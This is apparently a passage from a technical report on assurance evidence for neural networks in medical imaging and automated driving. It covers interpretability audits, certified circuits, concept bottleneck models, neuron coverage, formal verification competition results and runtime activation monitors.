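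*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a more direct test, using a classifier for collapsed lungs. In the training data, every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, so the classifier could succeed by detecting the drain. AI agents audit the features of a sparse autoencoder by looking at the five X-rays that activate each feature most strongly. However, the agents' instructions include a warning that the classifier may be relying on drains, so correctly labeling the drain features does not show that the agents would have discovered the problem without that hint.

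*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for a shortcut in individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate image patches to one another. It notes that behavioural research had already established that shortcuts occur in medical AI, but that its authors knew of no earlier work identifying the mechanism behind one in a medical image transformer.

All three studies describe features or explain shortcuts that researchers already expected. The driving work by Schwalbe and her co-authors exposed patterns of error, but in images whose labels already revealed the errors. None of this work shows internal analysis catching a dangerous fault that a competent test programme had missed. A manufacturer with such an example would have a much stronger case for giving the method credit.

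### Circuits and certified circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out one task. A circuit for recognising crocodiles might consist of filters for scales, teeth and long snouts, and the connections between them. Researchers usually find one by collecting images of crocodiles, ranking the network's components by their influence on the output, and keeping the most influential. They then switch off the rest and check whether the circuit still recognises crocodiles.

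The choice of images can change the answer. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Circuits* that replacing a few images with equally good ones may produce a different circuit. Their method works with any existing procedure for finding circuits:

1. Delete each image from the collection with a fixed probability, 60% in their main experiments on images.
2. Find the circuit for the images that remain, and repeat the process 1,000 times.
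3. Keep a component if it belongs to the circuit in more than 95% of the runs, allowing for sampling error. Exclude it if it is absent from more than 95%, and record no decision otherwise.

The guarantee covers changes to the collection of images. With at least 99.9% confidence, every decision to keep or exclude a component would stay the same after any *r* additions, deletions or replacements, where

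*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*⌋

with *τ* for the required share of runs, *p* for the probability of deletion, and ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down. For *τ* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, the fraction is 1.17, so *r* = 1. The result is certain to survive a change to one image. To survive five changes at the same *τ*, the method would have to delete about 89% of the images each time, which is difficult with a small collection.

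Anani and colleagues tested two sizes of ResNet (a convolutional network), an image transformer and the language model GPT-2 Small. The table shows results for the larger ResNet on 100 randomly chosen kinds of object. The team identified the circuits using ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
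| ImageNet-C (blurred and otherwise degraded) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unfamiliar conditions) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (chosen because they fool networks) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits needed 34% of the network's channels at their best, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits. On a task where GPT-2 compares numbers, they matched the ordinary circuit's accuracy with 75% fewer connections.

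The rise from 7% to 94% may overstate the improvement in recognition, because the test is easier for a circuit than for the full network. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own object, so a "crocodile circuit" that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%. The figures show that the circuit is enough to produce the right answer for crocodiles, but not that it can distinguish them from floating logs. To test that, a developer would have to count the circuit's false alarms on other images.

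The guarantee also offers limited protection against shortcuts. For digital watches, the method left out components that responded to hands and wrists, apparently because they did not contribute consistently across the photographs. But if every X-ray of a collapsed lung contains a drain, deleting X-rays at random never produces a set without drains, so the method would certify the drain components as a stable part of the circuit. The guarantee does not cover a new hospital or scanner. In an assurance case, it could answer the objection that the finding depended on the choice of a particular image. Other researchers have certified how faithfully a fixed circuit behaves when its input changes slightly, though only for small networks.

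### Concept bottleneck models

Developers can build a network with readable intermediate steps instead of trying to explain a finished one. The makers of IDx-DR did this with separate detectors for each kind of lesion. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "cloudy patch" and "fluid around the lung", and then calculates the diagnosis from those predictions alone. A radiologist can correct a wrong concept and see whether the diagnosis changes, without having to search for directions in the activations.

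The known weakness of these models is leakage, in which the concept scores carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. Suppose a model gives cloudy patches a score of 0.9 in X-rays from one hospital and 0.8 in those from another. Both scores mean "present", but the final step can use the difference to predict pneumonia more often at the first hospital, which has more pneumonia patients. The diagnosis would appear to be based on cloudy patches when the model was using the hospital. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would prevent this particular leak but might reduce accuracy.

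Leakage can make the names almost meaningless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* by De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models with random words in place of concepts can be about as accurate. The paper also describes a further difficulty, that concepts chosen in advance may not contain enough information for the task. Its method therefore takes the concepts from a network that has already learned the task:

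1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and discard features that hardly ever activate.
2. Show a multimodal language model (GPT-4.1) ten images that activate each feature and ten that do not, and have it propose a name.
3. Have the language model label up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not.
4. Train a new layer to predict these labels from the original network's activations, and a simple final classifier that uses only a few concepts for each decision.

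De Santis and colleagues report that their models were consistently more accurate than earlier concept bottleneck models that used equally few concepts. Limiting the number of concepts per decision reduces leakage, because fewer scores can carry hidden information to the final step. It doesn't eliminate leakage, since even a single score can carry some.

They train the new layer on the labels rather than use the autoencoder's features directly, because they regard each feature's name as only a hypothesis about what the feature does. This makes the concepts easier to check but produces a different model from the original. A manufacturer that sells the original network can't assume that a finding about the readable version also applies to the original, especially for images on which the two disagree. If it sells the readable version, the concepts do determine the output, and the assessor can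 concentrate on whether their names are accurate and how much information they carry beyond what those names describe.

### "The model uses anatomy, not artefacts"

The maker of a chest X-ray classifier wants to claim in its assurance case that the model "uses anatomy, not artefacts". It can support the first part by removing the features for infected tissue and showing that the classifier's score falls. The second part covers everything else in the network, so support for it depends on how complete the list of features is.

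Suppose a patient's pneumonia score is 0.2 and the device flags any score above 0. The named anatomical features contribute −0.3, and the part the autoencoder could not explain contributes 0.5. Without the unexplained part, the device would not have flagged this patient. An average over all patients could hide such cases, so the maker should report how many decisions would change if the network used only the named features.

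Running the autoencoder several times gives a rough idea of how many features it misses. Suppose two runs find 200 features each, and 140 of them match. Ecologists who catch and mark animals twice estimate the population by multiplying the sizes of the two catches and dividing by the overlap. The same method here gives 200 × 200/140 ≈ 286 features. The runs found 260 different ones, so about 26 would be missing. The estimate is probably too low, because both runs will find the easy features and miss the well-hidden ones.

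*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists features that change between runs with different random starting points among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders. It also lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using such methods for safety. If a marker feature appears in three runs out of ten, a maker that runs the analysis once has a 70% chance of missing it. Retraining the classifier adds another source of variation.

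A feature's name can be wrong even when the feature is stable. A feature that activates on X-rays with fluid at the base of the lungs might represent the fluid, or it might represent patients lying down, who are more likely to have been imaged on a portable scanner. One radiologist could call it anatomy and another an artefact, and the five images that activate it most strongly may fit both descriptions. Reviewers can settle the dispute by testing images that fit only one description: fluid in patients who were standing, and healthy patients who were lying down. They should predict from the name which of these will activate the feature before they see the results. Some features will remain hard to classify, such as one for chest drains, which are not anatomy but are often a sign that a doctor has already found a collapsed lung.

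The results may also not hold at new hospitals, where the classifier's accuracy is most in doubt. Cirillo and colleagues say the main limitation of these methods is poor performance on data that differ from the original data. A maker therefore has to repeat the analysis on images from sites whose data were not used for the autoencoder or the probes.

The evidence can support a much narrower claim. The maker might state that removing the features for markers, drains and image borders changed fewer than 1% of decisions on 2,000 X-rays from five hospitals. It could add that the same analysis found all 20 shortcuts that colleagues had secretly planted in comparable networks. If the 20 cases are independent, this result shows with 95% confidence that the analysis misses at most about 14% of shortcuts of the kind planted. Shortcuts that nobody thought to plant may be harder to find.

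## Measure coverage of the network and prove properties of it

Assessors of automotive software already accept one kind of evidence from inside a program. The software part of ISO 26262 (Part 6) recommends measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised. Researchers have tried to develop a similar measure for neural networks. Others have used a network's weights to prove how it behaves on every input in a given region, including untested ones.

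### Code coverage

Consider a braking routine with the instruction "if the distance is under 20 metres and the speed is over 10 km/h, brake". Developers can measure how thoroughly tests exercise it in three ways:

- Statement coverage is the share of instructions that the tests ran. One test at 15 metres and 30 km/h runs the brake command and reaches 100%.
- Branch coverage also counts the case in which the car does not brake, so it needs a second test, for example at 25 metres and 30 km/h.
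- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. A third test, at 15 metres and 5 km/h, shows this for the speed.

Full coverage doesn't prove the routine correct, because 20 metres may be the wrong distance. Measuring coverage can expose gaps, such as a leftover routine that no test has run.

Code coverage measures almost nothing about how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The program performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, and only the numbers differ. Processing one photograph of an empty road runs nearly every line of code, so coverage can be close to 100% before the detector has processed any image of a pedestrian.

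A developer who wants a better measure has to decide what counts as a unit of software. If the unit is the library routine that applies a filter, ordinary coverage works, but it shows only that the team tested the routine and nothing about the learned weights. If the unit is the trained network or a group of its layers, coverage needs a new definition. Two annexes of ISO/PAS 8800 address this. In the August 2024 draft, about six pages of Annex C cover adapting Part 6 for machine learning, and three pages of Annex F cover identifying software units within networks. The free preview contains only the headings, so it doesn't show which definition of a unit the annexes recommend or whether they recommend a substitute for code coverage. Both annexes are informative, so neither requires companies to measure coverage inside their networks.

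### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute in *DeepXplore* (2017). A unit of the network counts as covered if at least one test input raises its activation above a chosen threshold *t*:

neuron coverage = (units with an activation above *t* for at least one test input) / (all units)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the equivalent of statement coverage. It varies with the network and the tests. In three networks that read handwritten digits, the standard set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

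Pei and colleagues also used the measure to search for new tests. Their software runs several networks trained for the same task and alters an image until the networks disagree, while trying to activate units that earlier tests left inactive. If two networks disagree, at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the image. *TensorFuzz* (2018) applied a related technique from conventional software testing, coverage-guided fuzzing, which changes inputs at random and keeps those that increase coverage.

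Later measures use more of the information in each activation. Suppose a unit's activations ranged from 0 to 10 on the training images, and four test images produce activations of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. The table applies the definitions in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) to this unit.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, with *t* = 2 | Whether any activation exceeds the threshold | Covered |
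| *k*-multisection coverage, with *k* = 5 | How many of five equal sections of the training range the tests reach | 2 of 5 |
| Boundary coverage | Whether the tests go above and below the training range | 1 of 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | Whether the tests go above the training range | Covered |
| Top-*k* coverage | Whether the unit is ever among the *k* most active in its layer | Depends on the other units |

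Some boundary coverage targets are unreachable. A unit that replaces negative totals with zero can't produce an output below a training range that starts at 0, so a network of such units can't exceed 50% coverage.

The measure closest to MC/DC is sign-sign coverage, which *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes as among the most advanced structural measures. It counts the pairs of units in neighbouring layers for which the tests show that a change of sign in the first unit independently changes the sign of the second. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that reports six measures, including an MC/DC variant, and applies it to several image networks.

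### Full coverage from two tests

A network with two units shows how little full neuron coverage can mean. Both units use the function ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which replaces negative values with zero. The first unit computes ReLU(*x*), the second computes ReLU(−*x*), and the network adds the results. Only the first unit is active when *x* is positive, and only the second when *x* is negative. The output is always |*x*|, the absolute value of *x*.

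Suppose the developers wanted the network to compute *x*². They test it with 1 and −1. Each input activates a different unit, so neuron coverage is 100% for any threshold below 1. Both outputs are 1, which is correct. But for an input of 3, the network returns 3 instead of 9.

Tests of conventional code can miss such an error too, but a programmer wrote each branch to handle a particular case, so testing the branch tests that case. A network's units were not written to handle particular cases, so activating a unit once gives little reason to expect correct answers for other inputs that activate it.

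Multisection coverage would catch this error, because it requires inputs of several sizes. But it measures each unit separately. Twenty units have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 on/off combinations, yet two images may be enough to turn every unit both on and off. A detector tested with full coverage could handle umbrellas, rain and children separately and still miss a child under an umbrella in the rain.

Coverage is also a poor way to find shortcuts. If a pneumonia classifier has a unit that responds to one hospital's marker, every test image from that hospital activates it. The unit then counts as covered, and nothing in the coverage report indicates a problem.

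Experiments have added to these doubts. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its result in its title. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They modified existing methods for generating deceptive images so that the images would also activate more units. Tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, used images that looked less natural and produced predictions biased towards particular classes.

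Some researchers still defend the idea by analogy with conventional software. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that running more of a program raises the chance of finding a fault, and that coverage of a network should likewise depend on the activity of its neurons. The two-unit network shows where the analogy fails. Coverage can still help a team find gaps in its test set, but a high figure is not a reason for an assessor to believe that the detector is safe. If training images activate a unit and no test image does, the team can look at those training images to find out what the test set lacks.

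### Proving a statement for every input in a region

Formal verification uses the network's weights to prove that an output condition holds for every input in a region. A typical region contains all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and a typical condition is that the label stays the same. A verification tool can prove the statement, find a counterexample (an input that violates it), or run out of time.

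The two-unit network is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose *x* lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and the developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.35. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

- ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 0.3.
- −*x* lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so ReLU(−*x*) lies between 0 and 0.1.
- The sum lies between 0 and 0.4.

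The true range of |*x*| is 0 to 0.3, so the statement is true, but the bound of 0.4 is too high to prove it. The method is sound, because the true output cannot fall outside the calculated range. It is also loose, because it allows both units to reach their maximum at once, which would require *x* to be 0.3 and −0.1 at the same time.

Better methods keep track of how each unit depends on the input. Between −0.1 and 0.3, a straight line drawn through the endpoints of ReLU(*x*) never falls below it, and the same is true for ReLU(−*x*):

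ReLU(*x*) ≤ 0.75*x* + 0.075

ReLU(−*x*) ≤ −0.25*x* + 0.075

Adding these gives an upper bound of 0.5*x* + 0.15 for the output. The bound is highest at *x* = 0.3, where it equals 0.3. This proves the statement, and in this case 0.3 is also the output's exact maximum.

Another technique, branch and bound, divides the region into parts and bounds each one separately. For *x* between −0.1 and 0, the first unit is always off, and the interval bound is 0 to 0.1. For *x* between 0 and 0.3, the second unit is always off, and the bound is 0 to 0.3. Together they give the true range. The method can be slow, because each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases. The best current tools combine branch and bound with linear bounds and run on graphics processors.

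### DeepCert and haze

Limits on the change in each pixel suit some deliberate attacks on a network, but not weather. In a simple model, haze mixes every pixel's brightness *x* with the brightness of the haze *c*:

*x*′ = (1 − *h*)*x* + *hc*

Here *h* is the haze level, from 0 for clear air to 1 for a blank image. If *c* is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a haze level of 0.5 changes a black pixel from 0 to 0.4. That is about 100 times the change of 1/255 that many verification problems allow. A region that let every pixel change independently by 0.4 would contain images that nobody could recognise, and no classifier could give every image in it the same label.

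*DeepCert* (2021) avoids this by describing the change itself. A region defined by haze varies in one number, *h*, however many pixels the image has. A proof can cover every level of haze up to 0.3, including those that tests at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would miss. DeepCert supports both testing and verification for haze, blur and changes in contrast. It also produces counterexamples that engineers can look at, such as a hazy image that the network mislabels, and helps them choose the network that best suits the expected conditions.

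DeepCert's developers demonstrated it on classifiers for German traffic signs and small everyday images. A classifier gives each image one label, so "the label stays the same" is a clear condition to verify. Hawkins's haze result for the stop-sign detector needs more justification, because a detector has no single label to preserve. The result is also a mean average precision, which depends on how the detector ranks its boxes across the whole dataset, while a verification tool normally proves something about one image at a time. The detector's developer therefore has to state whether the haze result came from proofs or from tests at selected haze levels and, if from proofs, what the tool proved about each image.

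Even a proof about a detector may cover less than it seems to. The 2026 verification competition included a small detector, and a tool succeeded if it proved that the detector would still report the right object in at least one box with enough confidence. That condition permits false boxes elsewhere. It also applies to the network's raw output, and the software that later merges overlapping boxes could discard the box the proof was about.

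### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare their tools every year on standard problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools in its tables and reports 30 sets, with 3,618 problems on 553 networks.

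The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on five sets of problems that involve images.

| Network | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still reports the object after bounded pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
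| Traffic sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The label survives changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 in each pixel value | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image transformers with about 70,000 parameters | The label survives changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
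| Indoor object classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters | The label survives tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |

Size alone doesn't determine whether a network is verifiable. The tool proved every VGG16 property, although that network's 138 million parameters make it larger than many networks in cars, but it proved nothing about the much smaller traffic sign classifiers. Those classifiers reduce many of their internal values to −1 or +1, so a slight change in the image can switch a value from one to the other. Two of the three classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but those scores don't measure this sensitivity.

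A developer shouldn't expect to solve 94% of the problems for a new product, because the people who propose the problems in the main track choose the networks and the size of the regions, and some of them remove the easy cases. Nearly a third of those problems come from one set about classifying sentences, which uses networks of about 4,000 parameters.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. In one set of problems where networks sort small images into ten classes, a network trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255 labels 83.5% of the images correctly, and verification confirms that 66.0% are labeled correctly and keep that label under such changes. When the same architecture is trained for changes of 8/255, those figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. A carmaker would be unlikely to accept such a loss of accuracy in ordinary conditions for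 a proof about small pixel changes.

### Can an assessor trust the tool?

Verification tools can themselves contain bugs. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. The rules deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one.

Wrong proofs are harder to detect than wrong counterexamples, which anyone with the network can check by running it on the input. On the image transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. This could be a real advance, but ACT made ten errors elsewhere in the track. A false proof on the image transformers would probably have gone unnoticed, because images with known counterexamples had already been removed from the problem set. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal,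 that every tool output a proof that others can check. An assessor could then rely on a small, well-tested checking program instead of the much more complicated tool.

This would help most with tools whose code nobody has reviewed line by line. Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months using Anthropic's AI programming tool, Claude Code, came second in the competition, with 3,108 problems solved and no penalties. That result is some evidence that the tool works, but a manufacturer would need more before basing a safety claim on it.

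Rounding is another source of error, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. The organisers found that different software can disagree about counterexamples close to the limit. A car's processor may also store the weights with fewer digits than the computer that trained the network. The developer has to verify the version that will run in the car, or prove that the difference is too small to matter.

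### Compact proofs from explanations of the network

General verification tools don't require an explanation of why a network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) investigates whether having one can make proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, such as circuits. The paper's method turns such an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights.

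The test case was a very small transformer that picks the largest number from a list. Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, and running the network on all of them proves its accuracy without any explanation of how it works. If researchers know that the network compares numbers in pairs and copies the larger one, they could instead check the 64² = 4,096 possible pairs and calculate a limit on the effect of everything else the network does. This proof would be much shorter, but the accuracy it guarantees might be lower than the network's true accuracy.

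This trade-off can be used to test the explanation. Suppose the network is right 99% of the time. If the short proof guarantees 95% accuracy, the explanation accounts for most of what matters. If it guarantees only 20%, the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding led to shorter proofs and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Such a proof would appeal to an assessor who distrusts a researcher's account of a network, because the guarantee follows from the weights even if the account is mistaken.

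The main obstacle is the small remainder that an explanation doesn't cover. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of up to 0.01, and the right answer leads by 0.5. If the errors are independent and random, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically no more than about 0.1. But a proof has to assume the worst case, in which they add up to 1, so it fails. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases. These would be easier to obtain, but a developer could no longer claim that the result holds however the errors combine.

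Their transformer had one layer and lacked several components of ordinary networks. They also could not shorten one part of the proof much, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the network from the proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) credits two later papers, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, with developing the method, and recommends it for judging mechanistic explanations in general. Finding a sufficiently complete explanation would be the first difficulty for a pedestrian detector. Cirillo and colleagues rate the scalability of mechanistic methods as medium to low, because researchers have to test the network's components one by one. No compact proof for a network that processes camera images appears to exist yet.

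### From pixel changes to pedestrians

Formal verification works best when the inputs have a direct physical meaning. The competition's oldest problems concern 45 small networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers can write a requirement as a range of distances, angles and speeds. Three tools, including the winner, solved all 186 of these problems.

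Nobody can define "pedestrian" as a range of pixel values. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what a system should do and what its specification states. It expresses the safety of emergency braking as EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*, meaning that braking from any situation in a safe set *S* leads to a situation in *S*. The set describes positions and speeds on the road. To determine whether it is in *S*, the car has to identify correctly what is on the road, and a proof about pixels doesn't show that the network has done this.

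The usual proof shows only that the output is stable when the input changes slightly. A detector that misses a man in a wheelchair, and still misses him when every pixel changes slightly, is as stable as one that keeps finding him. A pneumonia classifier that relies on a hospital's marker can also be proved stable, because slight changes in brightness don't remove the marker.

The regions are also tiny compared with the variety of real scenes. An image for the competition's small detector has 52 × 52 × 3 = 8,112 values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, the region contains 3⁸¹¹² images, a number with 3,871 digits, but they would all look the same to a person. The regions for the indoor classifiers are similarly limited, covering camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 46 centimetres between frames at 30 frames per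 second, about 46,000 times as far.

The formula that Zhao and colleagues use for a network's probability of failure makes the consequence clear:

probability of failure = Σ *e*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

The network's probability of error is the sum of *p*(*x*)*e*(*x*) over all possible inputs *x*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of meeting *x* in use, and *e*(*x*) is 1 if the network is wrong about *x* and 0 if it is right. Proofs of correct behaviour could put a low upper bound on this sum if the proven regions contained most of the images the camera will record. In practice they contain almost none of them, because each region extends only a few steps of brightness from a test image, and the next pedestrian's image will differ from every test image by far more than that.

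Some researchers try to narrow the gap with networks that generate images. One set in the competition joins a generator, which produces an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, to a network that estimates the distance. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. This is much nearer to a driving requirement than a limit on pixel changes is. The winner proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. But a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so the developer also has to show that those images resemble real vehicles closely enough.

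Proofs are most useful when they extend test results. Suppose a stop-sign detector finds the sign in 970 of 1,000 clear frames, and a tool proves that in 940 of those, no haze up to level 0.3 would make it miss the sign. The developer can then claim a detection rate of at least 94% on these frames at any haze level up to 0.3. If the requirement is 95%, the team would have to examine the 30 frames that the detector got right but the tool couldn't verify. If it can prove 10 of them, it will have shown that the detector meets the requirement on these frames at every haze level in the range, which no finite number of tests could do. The claim still depends on how closely the haze formula matches real haze.

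## Monitor the network's activations in operation

Tests and proofs cover only a small part of what a product will meet in use, so developers can add a runtime monitor, which checks the network while it works and triggers a fallback when something looks wrong. Safety engineers already protect other parts this way. A brake controller, for example, may have hardware that checks its memory and puts the system into a safe state if it finds a corrupted value. An assessor judges that hardware by how many faults it catches and how often it intervenes without cause, and can judge a monitor of a network's activations in the same way. This avoids having to explain what the activations mean, which is the main difficulty with saliency maps, probes and circuits.

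Checking a network is still harder than checking memory, because a car on the road has no list of the pedestrians who are really there. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four indirect signs of an error: the network's output conflicts with another sensor's, breaks a known rule such as a law of physics, changes implausibly between frames, or was computed in an unusual way. Only the last requires access to the network's internals.

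### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the images in the training and test data. The network may still handle it correctly, for example by finding a stop sign in snow even though every training image showed dry weather. The network can also fail on an ordinary image, such as one of a child beside a parked van on a clear day. A monitor that looks for unusual images would reject the snow image and accept the image of the child.

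*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors for a detector that looked for the runway in 2,212 simulated images of landings. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of them. The approach monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the permitted range. The image monitor flagged unusual brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values or number of edges. The network monitor compared values in the last layer before the output with ranges recorded from correct detections. The table gives rates calculated from the published results.

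| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of all errors caught | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Image | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Network | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three together | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give about 20% in the last column, and the approach and image monitors did little better. The network monitor did almost twice as well as chance but still missed four in five errors.

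When the researchers added heavy noise to the images, the detector's error rate rose to 82%. The image monitor rejected every image, while the network monitor caught only 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied to the network is sensitive to the same disturbances as the network. The network monitor also checks only the boxes the detector draws, so it probably had nothing to check when the noise hid the runway completely. With light noise, the image monitor rejected nearly every image, although the detector was still right on 68% of them.

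### Output confidence as the baseline

An activation monitor is worth its cost only if it beats a simpler one that uses the network's output. A classifier with several classes turns its scores *z* into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(class *i*) = e^*z*ᵢ / Σⱼ e^*z*ⱼ

Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the leading class a probability of 94%. A basic monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability falls below a threshold such as 90%.

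The probabilities have to add up to 1, so one of them can be high even if the input belongs to none of the classes. Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it gave about 4,000 of them a probability above 95% of being a particular digit. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) notes that many common networks can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from their training data. If an unfamiliar image doubles the three scores to 8, 2 and 0, the leading class gets a probability of 99.7%.

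Developers can easily improve this baseline by scaling down the scores before applying softmax. Dividing them by 3 lowers the 94% to 61%. In the digit example, this adjustment and a threshold of 60% filtered out much of the clothing and still accepted the digits. A fair comparison should include a baseline tuned this way. Even a tuned baseline can't catch a pedestrian for whom an object detector draws no box, because there is no confidence value to check.

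### Distance from the training activations

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's activations are from those of the training images, allowing for how much each activation normally varies. For a single activation with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it is |*a* − *μ*|/*σ*. For a whole layer, the formula is

*D*(*a*) = √[(*a* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*)]

Here *a* lists the layer's activations, *μ* lists their averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how different activations vary together.

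Suppose two units of a pneumonia classifier each have an average activation of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image that produces activations of 6.5 and 6.5 has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5 from the average. An image that produces 6.5 and 3.5 has a distance of 6.7, because the combination is very rare even though each value is common enough by itself.

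A developer builds the monitor in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and record the activations of one layer.
2. Calculate the averages and the covariance matrix.
3. Calculate the distance for normal images kept apart from training, and set the threshold so that 95% of them fall below it.
4. In operation, raise an alarm for any image above the threshold.

When there are several classes, *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) calculates the distance to each one and uses the smallest. With a 95% threshold, the monitor raises a false alarm on about 5% of normal images.

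### Stored activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each unit is on or off. A positive activation counts as 1 and any other as 0, so a layer of five units might give the pattern 10110. The method works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and, for each class, store the patterns of those it classifies correctly.
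2. Also accept any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most *γ* positions. With *γ* = 1, the monitor accepts 10010 because it differs from 10110 only in the third position.
3. Using labelled validation images, increase *γ* until warnings are rare and often coincide with errors.
4. In operation, look up each new pattern under the class the network chose, and raise a warning if it is not there.

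On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. With *γ* = 0, the monitor raised warnings on 7.66% of images and caught 69% of the errors, as calculated from the published rates. With *γ* = 2, it raised warnings on 0.6% of images but caught only 16% of the errors.

For German stop signs, a monitor with *γ* = 3 raised warnings on 4.58% of images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. The percentages match 11 warnings in 240 images, six of them for misclassified images. With so few warnings, the true share of warnings that flag a misclassification could be anywhere from 28% to 79%.

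Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical one, because a warning always means that the stored patterns include neither the current pattern nor a close neighbour. But this guarantee only covers whether a pattern is new, so an assessor still needs test results to know how often the network errs with and without a warning. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also describes monitors that store each unit's minimum and maximum, much like the network monitor in the runway study.

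### Comparisons on medical and driving data

Recent studies have compared activation monitors with output confidence. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods on 14 medical datasets. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) included chest X-rays and skin images, and *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether monitors could detect missed objects in driving data from lidar, a laser sensor. All three report the AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen case it should flag than to one it should accept. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

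| Normal data | What the monitor should flag | Output confidence | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples, keyhole surgery and brain scans (average) | Related images with, for example, other diseases, species or instruments | 0.53 | 0.79 |
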